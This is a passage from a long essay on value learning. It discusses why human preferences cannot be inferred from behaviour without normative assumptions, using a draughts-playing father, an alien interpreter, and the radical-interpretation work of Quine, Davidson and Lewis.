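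Take any theory of mind M, however absurd, and let q be the rule that returns J for every theory. Then q(M) = J, so the aunt's attributions exclude no theory of mind, just as the father's policy excludes no reward function.

Each strange account of the father has a counterpart for the aunt. Suppose that all her attributions are answers to yes-or-no questions and that, on the sensible account, she says what she thinks unless the girl is listening, in which case she says the opposite.

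| Account of the father | Counterpart for the aunt |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: he wants nothing and simply acts this way | She has no opinion about anyone and simply talks this way |
| Greedy: he wants to make exactly the moves he makes | She means exactly what she says |
| Anti-greedy: he always makes the move he most dislikes | She believes the opposite of everything she says |
| Sign-flipped: his goals and his planner are both reversed | She lies except when the girl is listening |

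Collecting more of the aunt's remarks would not help to choose between these accounts. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, the relative probability of two theories never changes if they make the same predictions. A preference for simplicity has the same problem as before, though the argument against it again depends on an unproved conjecture.

The parallel is weaker for the greedy account. That account is useless for interpreting the father's moves because it treats every mistake as something he wanted. For the aunt's remarks, it implies only that she is sincere, as many people are most of the time. An observer who assumed that people mean what they say would misread tactful aunts but interpret many ordinary conversations correctly. The proof shows that some assumption is necessary at both levels, but a simple one may work much better for reports than for actions.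 Even a sincere aunt can be wrong about the father, though, so the algorithm would still need a reason to trust her opinion.

### How well the first four premises hold

The theorem supports only a weak form of the first premise, since the normative assumption it requires might be much less than a full theory of mind. The conclusion of the regress therefore applies only to an algorithm that starts without any normative assumption, even a small one.

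Few algorithms start with no theory of mind, because programmers supply assumptions without noticing, so the second premise matters less in practice. In *Is my result wrong?* Armstrong imagines someone building a detector for clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on although they would not want to read the article. The programmer collects examples, trains a neural network on them and adjusts the settings until the results look decent. Both the choice of examples and the judgement that the results look decent come from the programmer's own sense of what readers want. The programmer is putting their theory of mind into the system, though it can feel like debugging. *Humans interpreting humans* gives a subtler case, in which researchers assume near-perfect rationality for agents with few options but not for agents with many, because the results then look more human. Armstrong doesn't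 object to either practice as long as people know they are doing it, but he expects such systems to generalise badly, because the examples contain the programmer's judgements without the thinking that led to them.

The third premise leaves out looking inside the brain, the route Armstrong took in the exchange. It also assumes that people have a theory of mind separate from the rest of their thinking. One commenter on the Alice post thought that people probably model others by simulating them, assuming only that "humans are humans". If so, the aunt works out what the father wants by imagining herself at the board, and her attributions depend on her whole mind. There would be no short list of rules to extract, and an AI unlike a human could not use the same method.

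An algorithm could avoid the fourth premise by predicting attributions without interpreting them. Given enough examples, it could learn what the aunt would say about any game. If what the father wants is defined as what people like the aunt would say he wants, prediction is enough and there is no regress. Armstrong's remark that people's rules for inferring values are part of the definition of values suggests a definition of this kind. But under this definition people could never all be wrong about someone, and the critic's example of values X and Y was meant to show that they can be. Another commenter suggested extracting the judging algorithm from a human brain and running it long enough to reach Y. Someone would still have to decide which long runs count as reflection and which as fatigue, obsession or persuasion, which is also a judgement about a mind.

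### Whether attributions are easier to interpret

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, and Armstrong accepted a version of it when he agreed that people's normative assumptions are no easier to extract than their proto-preferences. A footnote in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the related claim that we can deduce someone's irrationality from their behaviour if we know their preferences, and their preferences if we know their irrationality. This suggests that preferences and theory of mind are equally hard to deduce, since whoever found one would soon have the other.

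The claim is informal and only roughly true in the father's two-situation world with its 256 planners. An observer who learns his reward function can see where his moves fall short of it, but 64 planners still fit his behaviour. These all produce the same moves from his actual goals but differ in what they would produce from other goals. An observer who learns his planner usually does better. Of the 175 planners that can produce his policy, 108 produce it from only one reward function, so in those cases the observer can work out his goals completely.

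A planner that everyone shares is even more useful. Suppose that a thousand people in this world share a planner that always turns different goals into different policies. Only 24 planners do this, so the observer needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits to identify the right one, which then reveals the goals of all thousand people. If each person had their own planner, drawn from all 256, the observer would lack 8 bits per person, or 8,000 in total. This supports Armstrong's first answer to the critic. Learning the shared rules doesn't remove the need for outside information, but it can greatly reduce the amount. The reduction depends on knowing that people share a planner, which the observer cannot learn from their behaviour.

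Armstrong offers an evolutionary reason to believe that people share the relevant machinery. "Natural selection is lazy", he writes in *Humans interpreting humans*, so different people assess each other with the same cognitive equipment, and each of them tends to use the equipment they apply to themselves. *Is my result wrong?* puts this into symbols. Let E_A(h) be what person A concludes about someone's preferences from a history h of that person's behaviour. Write h_K for the history of Karl's behaviour that others can see, and h*_K for his inner history, including deliberations that only he has access to. Then for two judges A and B,

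E_A(h_K) ≈ E_B(h_K) ≈ E_K(h*_K)

The judges roughly agree with each other, and both roughly agree with Karl's view of himself. If we take people at their word, we can check this by asking all three. But even perfect agreement would not show that Karl is right about what he wants. Armstrong therefore adds the normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what they actually are. Together with some assumption about how sincerely people report their opinions, this would let an algorithm stop at the first level. It could treat the aunt's verdict as evidence about the father without first needing the grandmother's verdict on the aunt.

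People's success at predicting each other does not justify this assumption, because good predictions do not confirm that E is right. Armstrong imagines a second module, P, that takes the output of E and predicts what the person will do next, usually correctly. If somebody's E reversed every goal and their P reversed it back, their predictions would be just as accurate. Armstrong finds P's success unsurprising because the two modules evolved together.

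A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* doubted that attributions would mean much to an outsider. When one person is angry with another, both understand the situation, but a non-human observer might not know whether it was watching a friend's passing tantrum, a commitment to kill, a joke, a piece of theatre or an act of war. The commenter also suspected that what people call their goals may only be signals to others. In that case, the judges and Karl could all agree and still be wrong.

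Armstrong also acknowledges that people's modules differ somewhat between individuals and cultures, and that they work well only in typical situations. He counts a broad range of situations as typical, including seventh-century China and, even more clearly, the universe of *Star Trek*, whose aliens are slight variations on modern humans. He excludes people who have redesigned their own minds and mergers of humans and AIs. He concludes that the theorem and the everyday experience of reading people are both correct. In his view, someone who wants to understand a neighbour should trust their instincts, but the theorem matters more to someone programming an AI that could change the world in unfamiliar ways.

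### A chain of reports

Two simple models can illustrate how much information attributions might carry. They are illustrations only, and neither is a model of real people.

In the first, the algorithm never sees the draughts game. The aunt tells a neighbour whether the father lost on purpose, the neighbour tells the postman, and so on through n reports. Each speaker passes on what they heard with probability p and says the opposite otherwise, independently of the others. The last report is correct if an even number of speakers reversed it. If r is the probability that the message is correct before a report, the probability afterwards is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). Each report therefore multiplies the distance from one half by 2p − 1, and after n reports the message is correct with probability

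(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

| Number of reports | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 75.6% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 55.4% | 50.0% |

Ten reports lose most of the information even when the speakers are fairly reliable, but a short chain preserves a good deal. A regress that stopped after two or three levels might therefore do little harm if people were reliable at each level. But the table is calculated for a listener who knows p. If p is 0.1, the message is right only 24.4 per cent of the time after three reports, and a listener who knew this could reverse it and be right 75.6 per cent of the time. A listener who cannot tell whether p is 0.9 or 0.1 learns nothing from three reports, because they don't know whether to reverse the message.

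### A panel of judges

In the second model, several people watch the same games and say after each one whether the father lost on purpose. The algorithm is not given the right answers. Each judge's probability of being right is the same in every game, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for estimating judges' error rates in this situation. With three judges, estimating them takes only a little algebra.

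Let a₁ be twice the first judge's probability of being right, minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who is always wrong. Define a₂ and a₃ in the same way. Let c₁₂ be how often the first two judges agree minus how often they disagree, as a share of all games. Because their mistakes are independent, c₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise for the other pairs. It follows that

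a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the first and second judges agree in 74 per cent of games, the first and third in 58 per cent, and the second and third in 56 per cent. Then c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.16 and c₂₃ = 0.12, so a₁² = 0.64 and a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If a₁ is 0.8, the three judges are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. If a₁ is −0.8, they are right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time, and the truth about each game is reversed.

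The algorithm has learned from agreement alone how informative each judge is and which judges lean the same way. It lacks only the one bit that would tell it whether to reverse everything. Someone could supply that bit by saying that the first judge is right more often than not. If 101 independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the algorithm can then follow the majority and be right about 98 per cent of the time. If someone supplies the wrong bit, it will be wrong that often.

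The assumption that judges err independently is weak, because Armstrong's reason to trust their attributions is also a reason to expect shared mistakes. Judges who use the same mental machinery will tend to misread the same games. Suppose that in one game out of ten, some feature of the father's play misleads everyone, so that each judge says the opposite of what they would otherwise have said. The majority of 101 judges is then right only about 88 per cent of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 90 per cent. The algorithm would not detect this, because the judges agree with each other just as often in the misleading games as in the others.

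The model also assumes that the judges are all answering the same question. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from a preference model's training data. Their examples include judges with different preferences, judges whose thinking looks irrational, and data that people labelled by different criteria. One onlooker may ask whether the father wanted to lose at the moment he moved, while another asks whether he would be glad about it afterwards. Their verdicts may differ even if both onlookers are reliable.

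People also disagree more about some questions than others. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong describes three situations in which chocolates differ in one detail and sell for different prices. He regards the first price difference as clearly a bias, the third as clearly a preference, and the second as debatable. A panel could probably settle the first and third, but a majority vote on the second would show only which view was more popular.

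### Nested thoughts and vicious circles

The regress concerns where a theory of mind comes from. It is easy to confuse with nested thoughts, such as the daughter thinking that her father thinks she hasn't seen the jump. Someone who already has a theory of mind can work these out by applying it repeatedly. Each further layer takes more effort and memory but requires no new assumption about how minds work. The regress arises even for a thought with no nesting, such as "he wants to win".

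The regress is also a circle, since an algorithm needs a theory of mind to learn a theory of mind. Some circles are harmless once a little information is added. The panel of judges is an example, because reliable judges are the ones who are usually right, and right answers are the ones that reliable judges give. One bit of information is enough to break that circle. A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* thought the problem of human values was similar, and compared values to the files on a computer. Someone who simulated every particle in the computer could predict its behaviour without mentioning files, and an argument like Armstrong's would then "prove" that computers have no files. But a rough definition, such as "files are what appears in the file viewer", is usable, though someone still has to say what counts as clicking on the viewer.

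One bit is enough for the panel because the model already contains a great many assumptions. Suppose the aunt has given a thousand yes-or-no verdicts, each either what she thinks or the reverse. If she is always honest or always lying, the algorithm needs one bit to interpret them all. If her honesty depends on whether the girl is listening, the algorithm needs two bits, one for each case. If her honesty also depends on whether the father is in the room, it needs four. Each further yes-or-no circumstance that matters doubles the number, so ten circumstances require 1,024 bits, more than the number of verdicts. With no assumption about what her honesty depends on, the algorithm needs a separate bit for each verdict, and learning which of the thousand were honest would not help it interpret the next.

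## Interpreting a stranger without shared assumptions

The aunt's relatives know roughly when to discount what she says, and most other people could guess. To explore how someone without that background would manage, Armstrong imagines an intelligent, well-meaning alien who wants to learn the human theory of mind. She soon notices that people talk differently in public and in private, and differently when they are calm and when they are very emotional. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she concludes that humans are too, and that what they say calmly and in private is a formality.

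Suppose the alien watches the draughts game. The father groans in front of the whole family that he never saw the jump. Later, he quietly tells his wife that he let the girl win. The alien believes the first remark and disregards the second, so she decides that he wanted to win and played badly.

Armstrong wrote the story after Rohin Shah questioned whether a theory of mind could be unlearnable for a very intelligent observer. It would be *strongly unlearnable* if the observer could never learn it, even with infinite time and perfect rationality, and *weakly unlearnable* if a clever, motivated observer with plenty of data could not learn it in a reasonable time. Armstrong adds that an observer might learn most of a theory of mind and miss only a few unimportant parts. It also matters whether the observer can talk to people or only watch them.

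The strong claim follows from the theorem about planners and reward functions if the observer assumes nothing. Talking to people would not help such an observer, because conversation is also behaviour. The alien, however, starts with her own complete theory of mind, which is wrong about humans in one respect. The story is about whether evidence would correct that error.

### How the error survives correction

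She finds plenty of support for her view. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, which fits the praise better than the mockery. She explains the mockery as a ritual that helps friends bond. When some people write calmly that strong emotions are authentic, she takes this as a truth that slipped out in an insincere moment. She knows that public speech is full of contradictions, but according to her several theories about them, the contradictions in private speech are a much bigger problem.

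Watching the family for longer doesn't help, because people do most of their serious thinking about what they want in calm and private moments, when she doesn't take them at their word. Even after another thousand evenings with them, she would still believe their groans and disregard their quiet remarks.

Suppose somebody takes the alien aside and calmly explains her mistake. The explanation is a calm private remark, so she gives it no weight. She politely agrees, because she thinks people do this in such conversations, and the person leaves satisfied. She saves her real opinions for emotional public statements out of consideration for humans, who discount such statements. It could take people a long time to find out that she still disagrees. Her actions may not reveal it either, because an alien who wants to help us and believes our public speech might act just like one who believes our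 private speech and has whimsical aims.

Once people understand the problem, they can try telling her the truth loudly and in public. But other people will be shouting other things, and she has no reason to prefer this message. She even has a reason to trust it less, because the speakers worked it out calmly in private beforehand, which makes it sound odd. For illustration, suppose she believes that a private meeting comes before 5 per cent of sincere public outbursts and 80 per cent of insincere ones. Learning of such a meeting multiplies the odds that an outburst was insincere by 16. If she had thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely, she would now be 94 per cent sure that the outburst was insincere.

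She may then refine her theory by adding that a staged public outburst is no more sincere than the private opinion it expresses. Armstrong points out that this addition is true. But she believes that private opinions are insincere, so learning this makes her harder to correct, because she now dismisses the only kind of evidence that might have changed her mind.

People's first explanations of themselves would also be vague or wrong, because we notice many features of our own minds and cultures only when we meet someone who lacks them. She would be right to doubt these explanations. Armstrong compares her to anthropologists, who often join in the life of a community instead of just questioning its members. Otherwise they could not tell what people are likely to be honest about, or even what people mean by their words. But anthropologists interpret what they see mostly with their own theory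 of mind, which works because they are human too.

### Ways she might find out

Readers of the story suggested several remedies. One proposed that the alien ignore what people say about their preferences, since people deceive themselves, and watch what they trade or how they spend scarce energy. Armstrong replied that this needs a very good model of human irrationality. The alien would see profitable opportunities that nobody takes, and might conclude that people do not want to be rich. A reply suggested that she could point an opportunity out to someone. If they take it, they probably hadn't noticed it before, but they might also have seen it long ago and forgotten it, or lacked the knowledge to exploit it. An example in the same discussion was that ants like sugar, but nobody expects every ant within ten miles to set off for a spill in the kitchen. Armstrong agreed that her model has to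 distinguish not knowing from not caring, and both from being unable to plan that far ahead, but he doubted that this was feasible. Another reader was willing to conclude that most people care more about fitting in than about being rich. That may be true, but people who want to be rich and are bad at achieving it would leave the same trading record.

Comparing what people say with the facts would work better. The alien could pick questions whose answers she can check, such as who ate the last biscuit, and count how often people tell the truth in each setting. If private answers were right 95 per cent of the time and public ones 70 per cent, she would have evidence against her theory. Stokhof, in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, explains why a habitual liar can be caught this way. What people say is linked to what they do, and they cannot choose everything they do. A liar who completely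 separated their words from their actions would escape detection.

A similar proposal was for the alien to copy experimental psychologists and test people on facts they had a motive to lie about. Armstrong replied that psychologists start with roughly the same theory of mind as everyone else. This is a fair point about motives, since the alien may not know who would want to lie about a biscuit, but she can count correct answers without knowing that. The proposal still works if she assumes that people who are truthful in private about biscuits are also truthful in private about their wishes. She couldn't check this directly, because wishes can't be filmed, but it is a small assumption compared with a whole theory of mind.

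Labelled examples are the most promising remedy. One reader argued that, since no "ought" follows from an "is", any AI needs some examples marked as good or bad, and that these would also teach it whether to trust an excited supervisor or a calm one. The reader suspected that the alien went wrong by fitting human behaviour to a bad template, such as noisy rationality. Armstrong takes a similar view, and wrote in the same discussion that an AI needs labelled information, not just observation, to infer the human theory of mind correctly. This remedy is available for an AI but not for the alien, because designers can build a program that treats their labels as correct, whereas the alien must first decide whether whoever offers her labels is sincere. Nobody yet knows how many labels an AI would need. A single label would correct the alien's mistake, but only because Armstrong has told us what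 the mistake is.

One reader was surprised by the alien's confidence and would have expected enormous uncertainty to stop her from acting. Armstrong answered that she might already predict human behaviour much better than we do, so her confidence depends on whether she has the right kind of philosophical doubt. She would have to realise that her successful predictions don't support her view of which speech is sincere. That might keep her from acting on a mistake, but she still wouldn't know which interpretation to adopt.

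Another reader doubted that she was mistaken. Some people use strong emotion to say what they would otherwise hold back, and their outbursts may be more honest than their calm statements. Armstrong had already allowed that simply preferring calm and private speech is too crude. But if humans disagree about when they are sincere, they will also disagree about the labels.

Armstrong isn't sure whether the alien's problem is unsolvable. She may need only a few key assumptions and be able to learn the rest by observation, but he offers the story as a warning that she may need much stronger ones. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* he is more definite, and expects that humans and aliens would misjudge each other's motives however much information they had, because the human ability to assess motives comes from our evolution, not from pure logic. The story doesn't support a claim this strong,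 since an alien who happened to start with the right assumption about sincerity would not make this mistake.

### Quine's translator

Philosophers had studied a similar stranger decades earlier. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of a people no outsider has ever contacted. He called this task *radical translation*. The linguist has no interpreter or dictionary and can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

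The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether people agree, rather than just wait for more remarks of this kind. Otherwise, a speaker might say "animal" on one occasion, "white" on another and "rabbit" on a third, and the linguist would never learn that all three words can apply to the same creature. To understand people's answers, he needs to recognise yes and no. Gestures are an unsafe guide, since Quine notes that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of ours. If people answer either "evet" or "yok", the linguist can repeat back to them what they have just said and see which word they usually answer with. He can also try each word as a reply to their remarks and see which one leaves them calmer.

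The panel of judges lacked this kind of information, the one bit needed to decide whether to reverse everything. The linguist gets it by assuming that people agree with what they have just said and prefer agreement to contradiction. These are assumptions about minds, though very modest ones. Quine treats the result as a working hypothesis, which the linguist may drop if he later runs into extraordinary difficulties.

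Even if people assent to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?", the word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, to undetached parts of rabbits, to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or to the abstract quality of rabbithood. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he must first translate "the same". If he translates a certain expression as "are the same", he will conclude that gavagais are rabbits, but if he translates it as "are stages of the same animal", he will conclude from the same answers that they are rabbit stages. A change in one part of the translation makes up for a change in another, just as a reversed planner makes up for a reversed reward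 function in the sign-flipped account of the father.

Quine concludes that two translation manuals could fit everything that every speaker is disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He writes that in such cases there isn't even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". He gives no actual pair of rival manuals, explaining that producing one would mean doing the whole translation a second time. Dolan (1967) objected that the conclusion does not follow from Quine's criteria, because they leave out much of the evidence that bears on a translation. That objection does not apply to Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume an observer who knows everything a person would do in any situation.

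The choice of interpretation also matters less in the rabbit example than in the father's case. A visitor who orders gavagai for dinner will get the same meal whether the word means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, but the draughts coach's advice depends on which account he accepts.

### Davidson and the principle of charity

Translators can exclude some interpretations because, as Quine observes, when a translation makes people say something startlingly false, the fault probably lies in the translation. If a traveller reports that certain villagers accept contradictions, he has probably misunderstood their words for "and" or "not". A Spaniard who says "no hay nada" (word for word, "there is not nothing") means that there is nothing, and isn't breaking a law of logic. Quine compares his maxim with what the philosopher N. L. Wilson had called the principle of charity, the rule that a name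 refers to whichever individual makes the most statements true. Later philosophers used the term for the broader rule of interpreting others as having mostly true beliefs and acting mostly reasonably.

Donald Davidson put charity at the centre of a theory of interpretation that he was already developing by 1970. His version of the problem, which he called *radical interpretation*, is circular because the interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to work out what a sentence means, and has to know what the sentence means to work out what the speaker believes (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson therefore requires a theory that works out beliefs and meanings together, using evidence that someone who doesn't know the language could collect.

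Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an example with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of the small mast at the back. A ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you and is right about where the mast is. So you assume his belief is reasonable and revise your view of what he means.

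To interpret a complete stranger, Davidson starts from the sentences that the stranger accepts as true. The interpreter matches each sentence to what he himself takes the circumstances to be when the stranger accepts it, and so assumes at the start that the stranger is mostly right. He can revise the matches later for simplicity, or to allow for mistakes that anyone might make in the stranger's position. Davidson argues that this "charity is forced on us" because nobody can identify a stranger's mistakes before interpreting most of what the stranger says. Someone who began by assuming that the stranger was usually wrong would have no reason to prefer one translation to another.

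Davidson also encountered a form of the regress. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian claims to be translating Plutonian, which we can't translate. Davidson notes that we would then wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian's own words correctly. An interpreter can help us only if we can already interpret the interpreter, and asking the grandmother about the aunt had the same problem.

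Charity breaks Davidson's circle by holding one unknown nearly fixed while the interpreter works out the other. It would not have helped the alien, because she was already being charitable when she assumed that humans are sincere in the same situations as her own kind. Interpreters apply charity by their own standards, and hers differed from ours. Piper raises a related worry in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, asking whether we can ever understand others on their own terms or must always fit their behaviour to our own agendas and preconceptions.

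### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, accepts that charity depends on the interpreter's opinions, but asks whether we should rely on opinions we don't hold instead. He states the problem more generally than Quine or Davidson. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his whole history, and what would happen to him under other conditions. From these facts, the interpreter must work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts could determine the facts about Karl's mind, and isn't offering a practical method. He proposes six constraints on any correct answer.

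| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, by our lights, given his life history |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences |
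| Manifestation | Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours |

Lewis improves on the simple version of charity, which would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. Karl has had a different life, so we should not credit him with beliefs he had no reason to form, and we should expect him to make the mistakes we would have made in his place. Lewis therefore looks for a method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. He also looks for a set of basic values that would produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. Even the method and the values are shared only approximately, because upbringing can change them. For example, Karl may have learned to distrust hasty generalisations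 or to like raw eel.

The Manifestation principle has an exception for cases in which Karl has a special reason for deception or secrecy, and the alien's error falls entirely within it. To apply the exception, an interpreter already needs some idea of what Karl wants, because otherwise she can't tell when he has a reason to deceive. Lewis adapts a procedure from Davidson that deals with this by repeated approximation. The interpreter makes a charitable first guess about Karl's beliefs and desires, uses it to set aside the occasions on which he seems to have a motive for deception, and interprets the rest of his speech. She then revises the guess, and starts again if the revision changes which occasions to set aside. Lewis hopes that the process will settle down after a few rounds. But a stable interpretation may still be wrong. The alien's is stable too, and she reached it from a different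 first guess.

Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating his speech at that stage as behaviour like any other. He then asks what Karl's sentences mean. If separating these steps would lose information, Lewis would look for the complete interpretation that best satisfies all six constraints at once.

The constraints come from what Lewis calls our general theory of persons, the common-sense platitudes about how beliefs, desires, meanings and actions fit together. He thinks these platitudes roughly define belief and desire, so nothing could count as Karl's desires unless it more or less conformed to them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the platitudes are normative assumptions, and Lewis's interpreter has them from the start. Lewis (1983) later added, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that his statement of the problem was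 too individualistic and would be right only if Karl were a unique being.

### What charity excludes

Two of the constraints, Rationalization and Charity, bear most directly on the father's goals. Lewis's version of Rationalization requires the father's action to have at least as much expected utility as any other action open to him, given the beliefs and desires that the interpreter ascribes to him. This excludes the anti-greedy account, on which he always makes the move he most dislikes, and the sign-flipped account, on which he wants to beat his daughter and reliably picks the losing move.

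A theorist can get around Rationalization by changing the father's beliefs. Perhaps he wants to beat her and thinks that a player wins at draughts by losing all his men. Leaving the piece hanging would then make sense. But a theorist who wants to reverse all of the father's aims has to change his beliefs everywhere to match. The father would eat because he wants to starve and thinks that food causes starvation, and he would take the early train because he wants to be late and thinks that it arrives last. Charity about beliefs rules out this interpretation, because it makes the father wrong about nearly everything despite a lifetime of evidence.

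The greedy account passes Rationalization, since the father wants to make exactly the moves he makes. The indifferent account also passes if we apply the formula literally, because all actions are tied for best for a man who wants nothing. We need charity about desires to exclude these two accounts. In the father's place, we would want some things, and we would not want to lose the club final.

| Account of the father | Rationalization | Charity |
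|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Passes, if he thought his piece was safe in the final | Passes, as an understandable slip |
| Indifferent | Passes, because all moves are tied | Fails, because he wants nothing |
| Greedy | Passes | Fails, because he wants to lose the final |
| Anti-greedy | Fails | Fails, because he dislikes everything he does |
| Sign-flipped | Fails, unless he has absurd beliefs | Fails, because of those beliefs and because he wants to lose the final |

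Charity therefore rules out all four of the strange accounts, which a preference for simplicity could not be shown to do. Charity helps much less in deciding whether the father let his daughter win last Sunday. If he wanted her to win, he had a common desire and made no mistake. If he wanted to win and missed the jump, he also had a common desire and made one common mistake. Both accounts make him mostly right and mostly reasonable. An interpreter who always chose the account with the fewest mistakes would conclude that he let her win, but would also have to deny that he overlooked anything in the club final if some fairly normal desire could explain the move.

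An interpreter needs to know how many false beliefs are as bad as one odd desire to decide such cases, and Lewis doesn't say. The interpreter faces the same choice between an irrational influence and an unusual pleasure when explaining the bidder in the chocolate auction. Lewis accepts that different ways of balancing the constraints can lead to different answers, and suggests a compulsive thief's confused desires as an example. The constraints don't rule out the alien's theory either, because it treats people as reasonable. She thinks people who mock their rulers in private are sensibly strengthening their friendships.

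The principle of charity assumes a lot, even though people can state it in a sentence, because it refers to what we believe, what we want and which mistakes we find understandable. A human interpreter can supply all of this from experience and from whatever starting assumptions infants have. An algorithm without a theory of mind would need someone to provide it, though it is most of what the algorithm was supposed to learn, or would need a formal rule that rewards competence without mentioning anyone's opinions.

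### Whether there is a fact to find

Quine and Lewis disagree about what would follow if two interpretations satisfied every constraint. Quine thinks there would be no fact about which was right. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy in grammar and in cases of compromise, but he denies that two interpretations that attribute different beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, so he is stating a belief rather than arguing for it. He also assumes that two physically identical people could not differ in what they believe or want.

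Armstrong is closer to Quine. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he argues that attributing particular preferences to someone is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described the *intentional stance* as a way of making predictions. We decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, but we can better predict the path of a planet by thinking about matter and physical laws.

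Armstrong's *preference stance* has a different purpose. It splits a person into preferences and failures of rationality to find out which preferences to satisfy, and the most useful split for that need not be the best one for prediction. He thinks the two seem alike because we use the same evolved mental equipment for both, and assume that what is easy for us to think is simple in itself. People once used that equipment to explain the weather and concluded that Thor was angry. This is an easy thought for a human, but a full description of an angry mind is far more complicated than the theory of electromagnetism.

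Armstrong was replying to a reader, Veedrac, who continued to disagree. Preferring one thing to another ordinarily means liking it more, and Veedrac argues that liking is a real emotional state. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to a life of agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is factually mistaken. On this view, the reward function R is only a numerical model of something real. We could build a thermometer that gives hotter things lower numbers, and its rule would be no more complicated than the usual one, but heat would still not be a matter of interpretation. Unlike Thor, people are something we see, and a person who did see Thor in the sky throwing lightning would be right to believe in him.

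The comparison with temperature supports Veedrac only up to a point. Whatever scale we use, heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one, so anyone can find out which is which. The matching test for preferences would be that people move towards what they like, but whether they move towards it or away from it is part of what an observer would need to establish. Veedrac could answer that each of us feels the difference between happiness and agony directly. That is a good reason to think there is a fact about which is which, but an outsider can't measure the feeling.

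Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not describe us as having any specific set of preferences. He said this does not trouble him, because we can define our preferences well enough with our own empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac asked whether he would say the same of a superintelligent observer that fully understood conscious experience. If understanding conscious experience includes knowing which states feel good and which feel bad, such an observer would already have the information that behaviour leaves out.

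If preferences are a stance that an interpreter takes, the alien has missed no fact about the father. She reads him in a way that humans reject, and an algorithm that reproduced the human reading would have learned all there is to learn about his preferences. The regress then stops once someone decides whose readings count, and whether they count before or after reflection. Nothing beyond the readings could show that this decision was wrong.

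If preferences are real inner states that cause behaviour, the alien is wrong about the father, and we could be wrong about him too. The regress becomes a problem of evidence, since there is a right answer but an observer can't identify it from the father's behaviour, which is the same under every account in the table. A realist still needs an assumption that connects inner states with something observable, but this assumption is a hypothesis that may be true or false, whereas on the other view it is a decision. Realists also have more reason to look inside the head. One reader of the alien story argued that a perfect simulation of his own brain must contain his preferences, since he knows what they are. After Armstrong's reply, he accepted that someone would still have to specify which part of the simulation "feels like" it has values, and that this is a similar problem.

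Another reader of the story thought that a person's preferences belong to their conscious part, and that an algorithm that failed to find this part might serve the rest of the organism instead, leaving the conscious person trapped in their own body, "mute and helpless". On the realist view this would be a terrible factual mistake, while on Armstrong's view it would be an interpretation that almost everyone would reject. On either view, an observer who had only the person's behaviour could not rule it out.

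## How children acquire a theory of mind

The girl who won at draughts is six, and she may already suspect that her father let her win. Nobody gave her a list of normative assumptions, and she could not have understood one as a baby. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that she must have started with some assumptions. Developmental psychologists disagree about what children start with, and some of their theories require far more to be innate than others do.

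Most of the evidence concerns false beliefs, because predicting that someone will act on a mistaken belief requires a child to do more than describe how things are. In the standard test, a doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. From about age four, most children correctly choose the basket, while younger children usually point to the box. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs.

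### Inborn concepts

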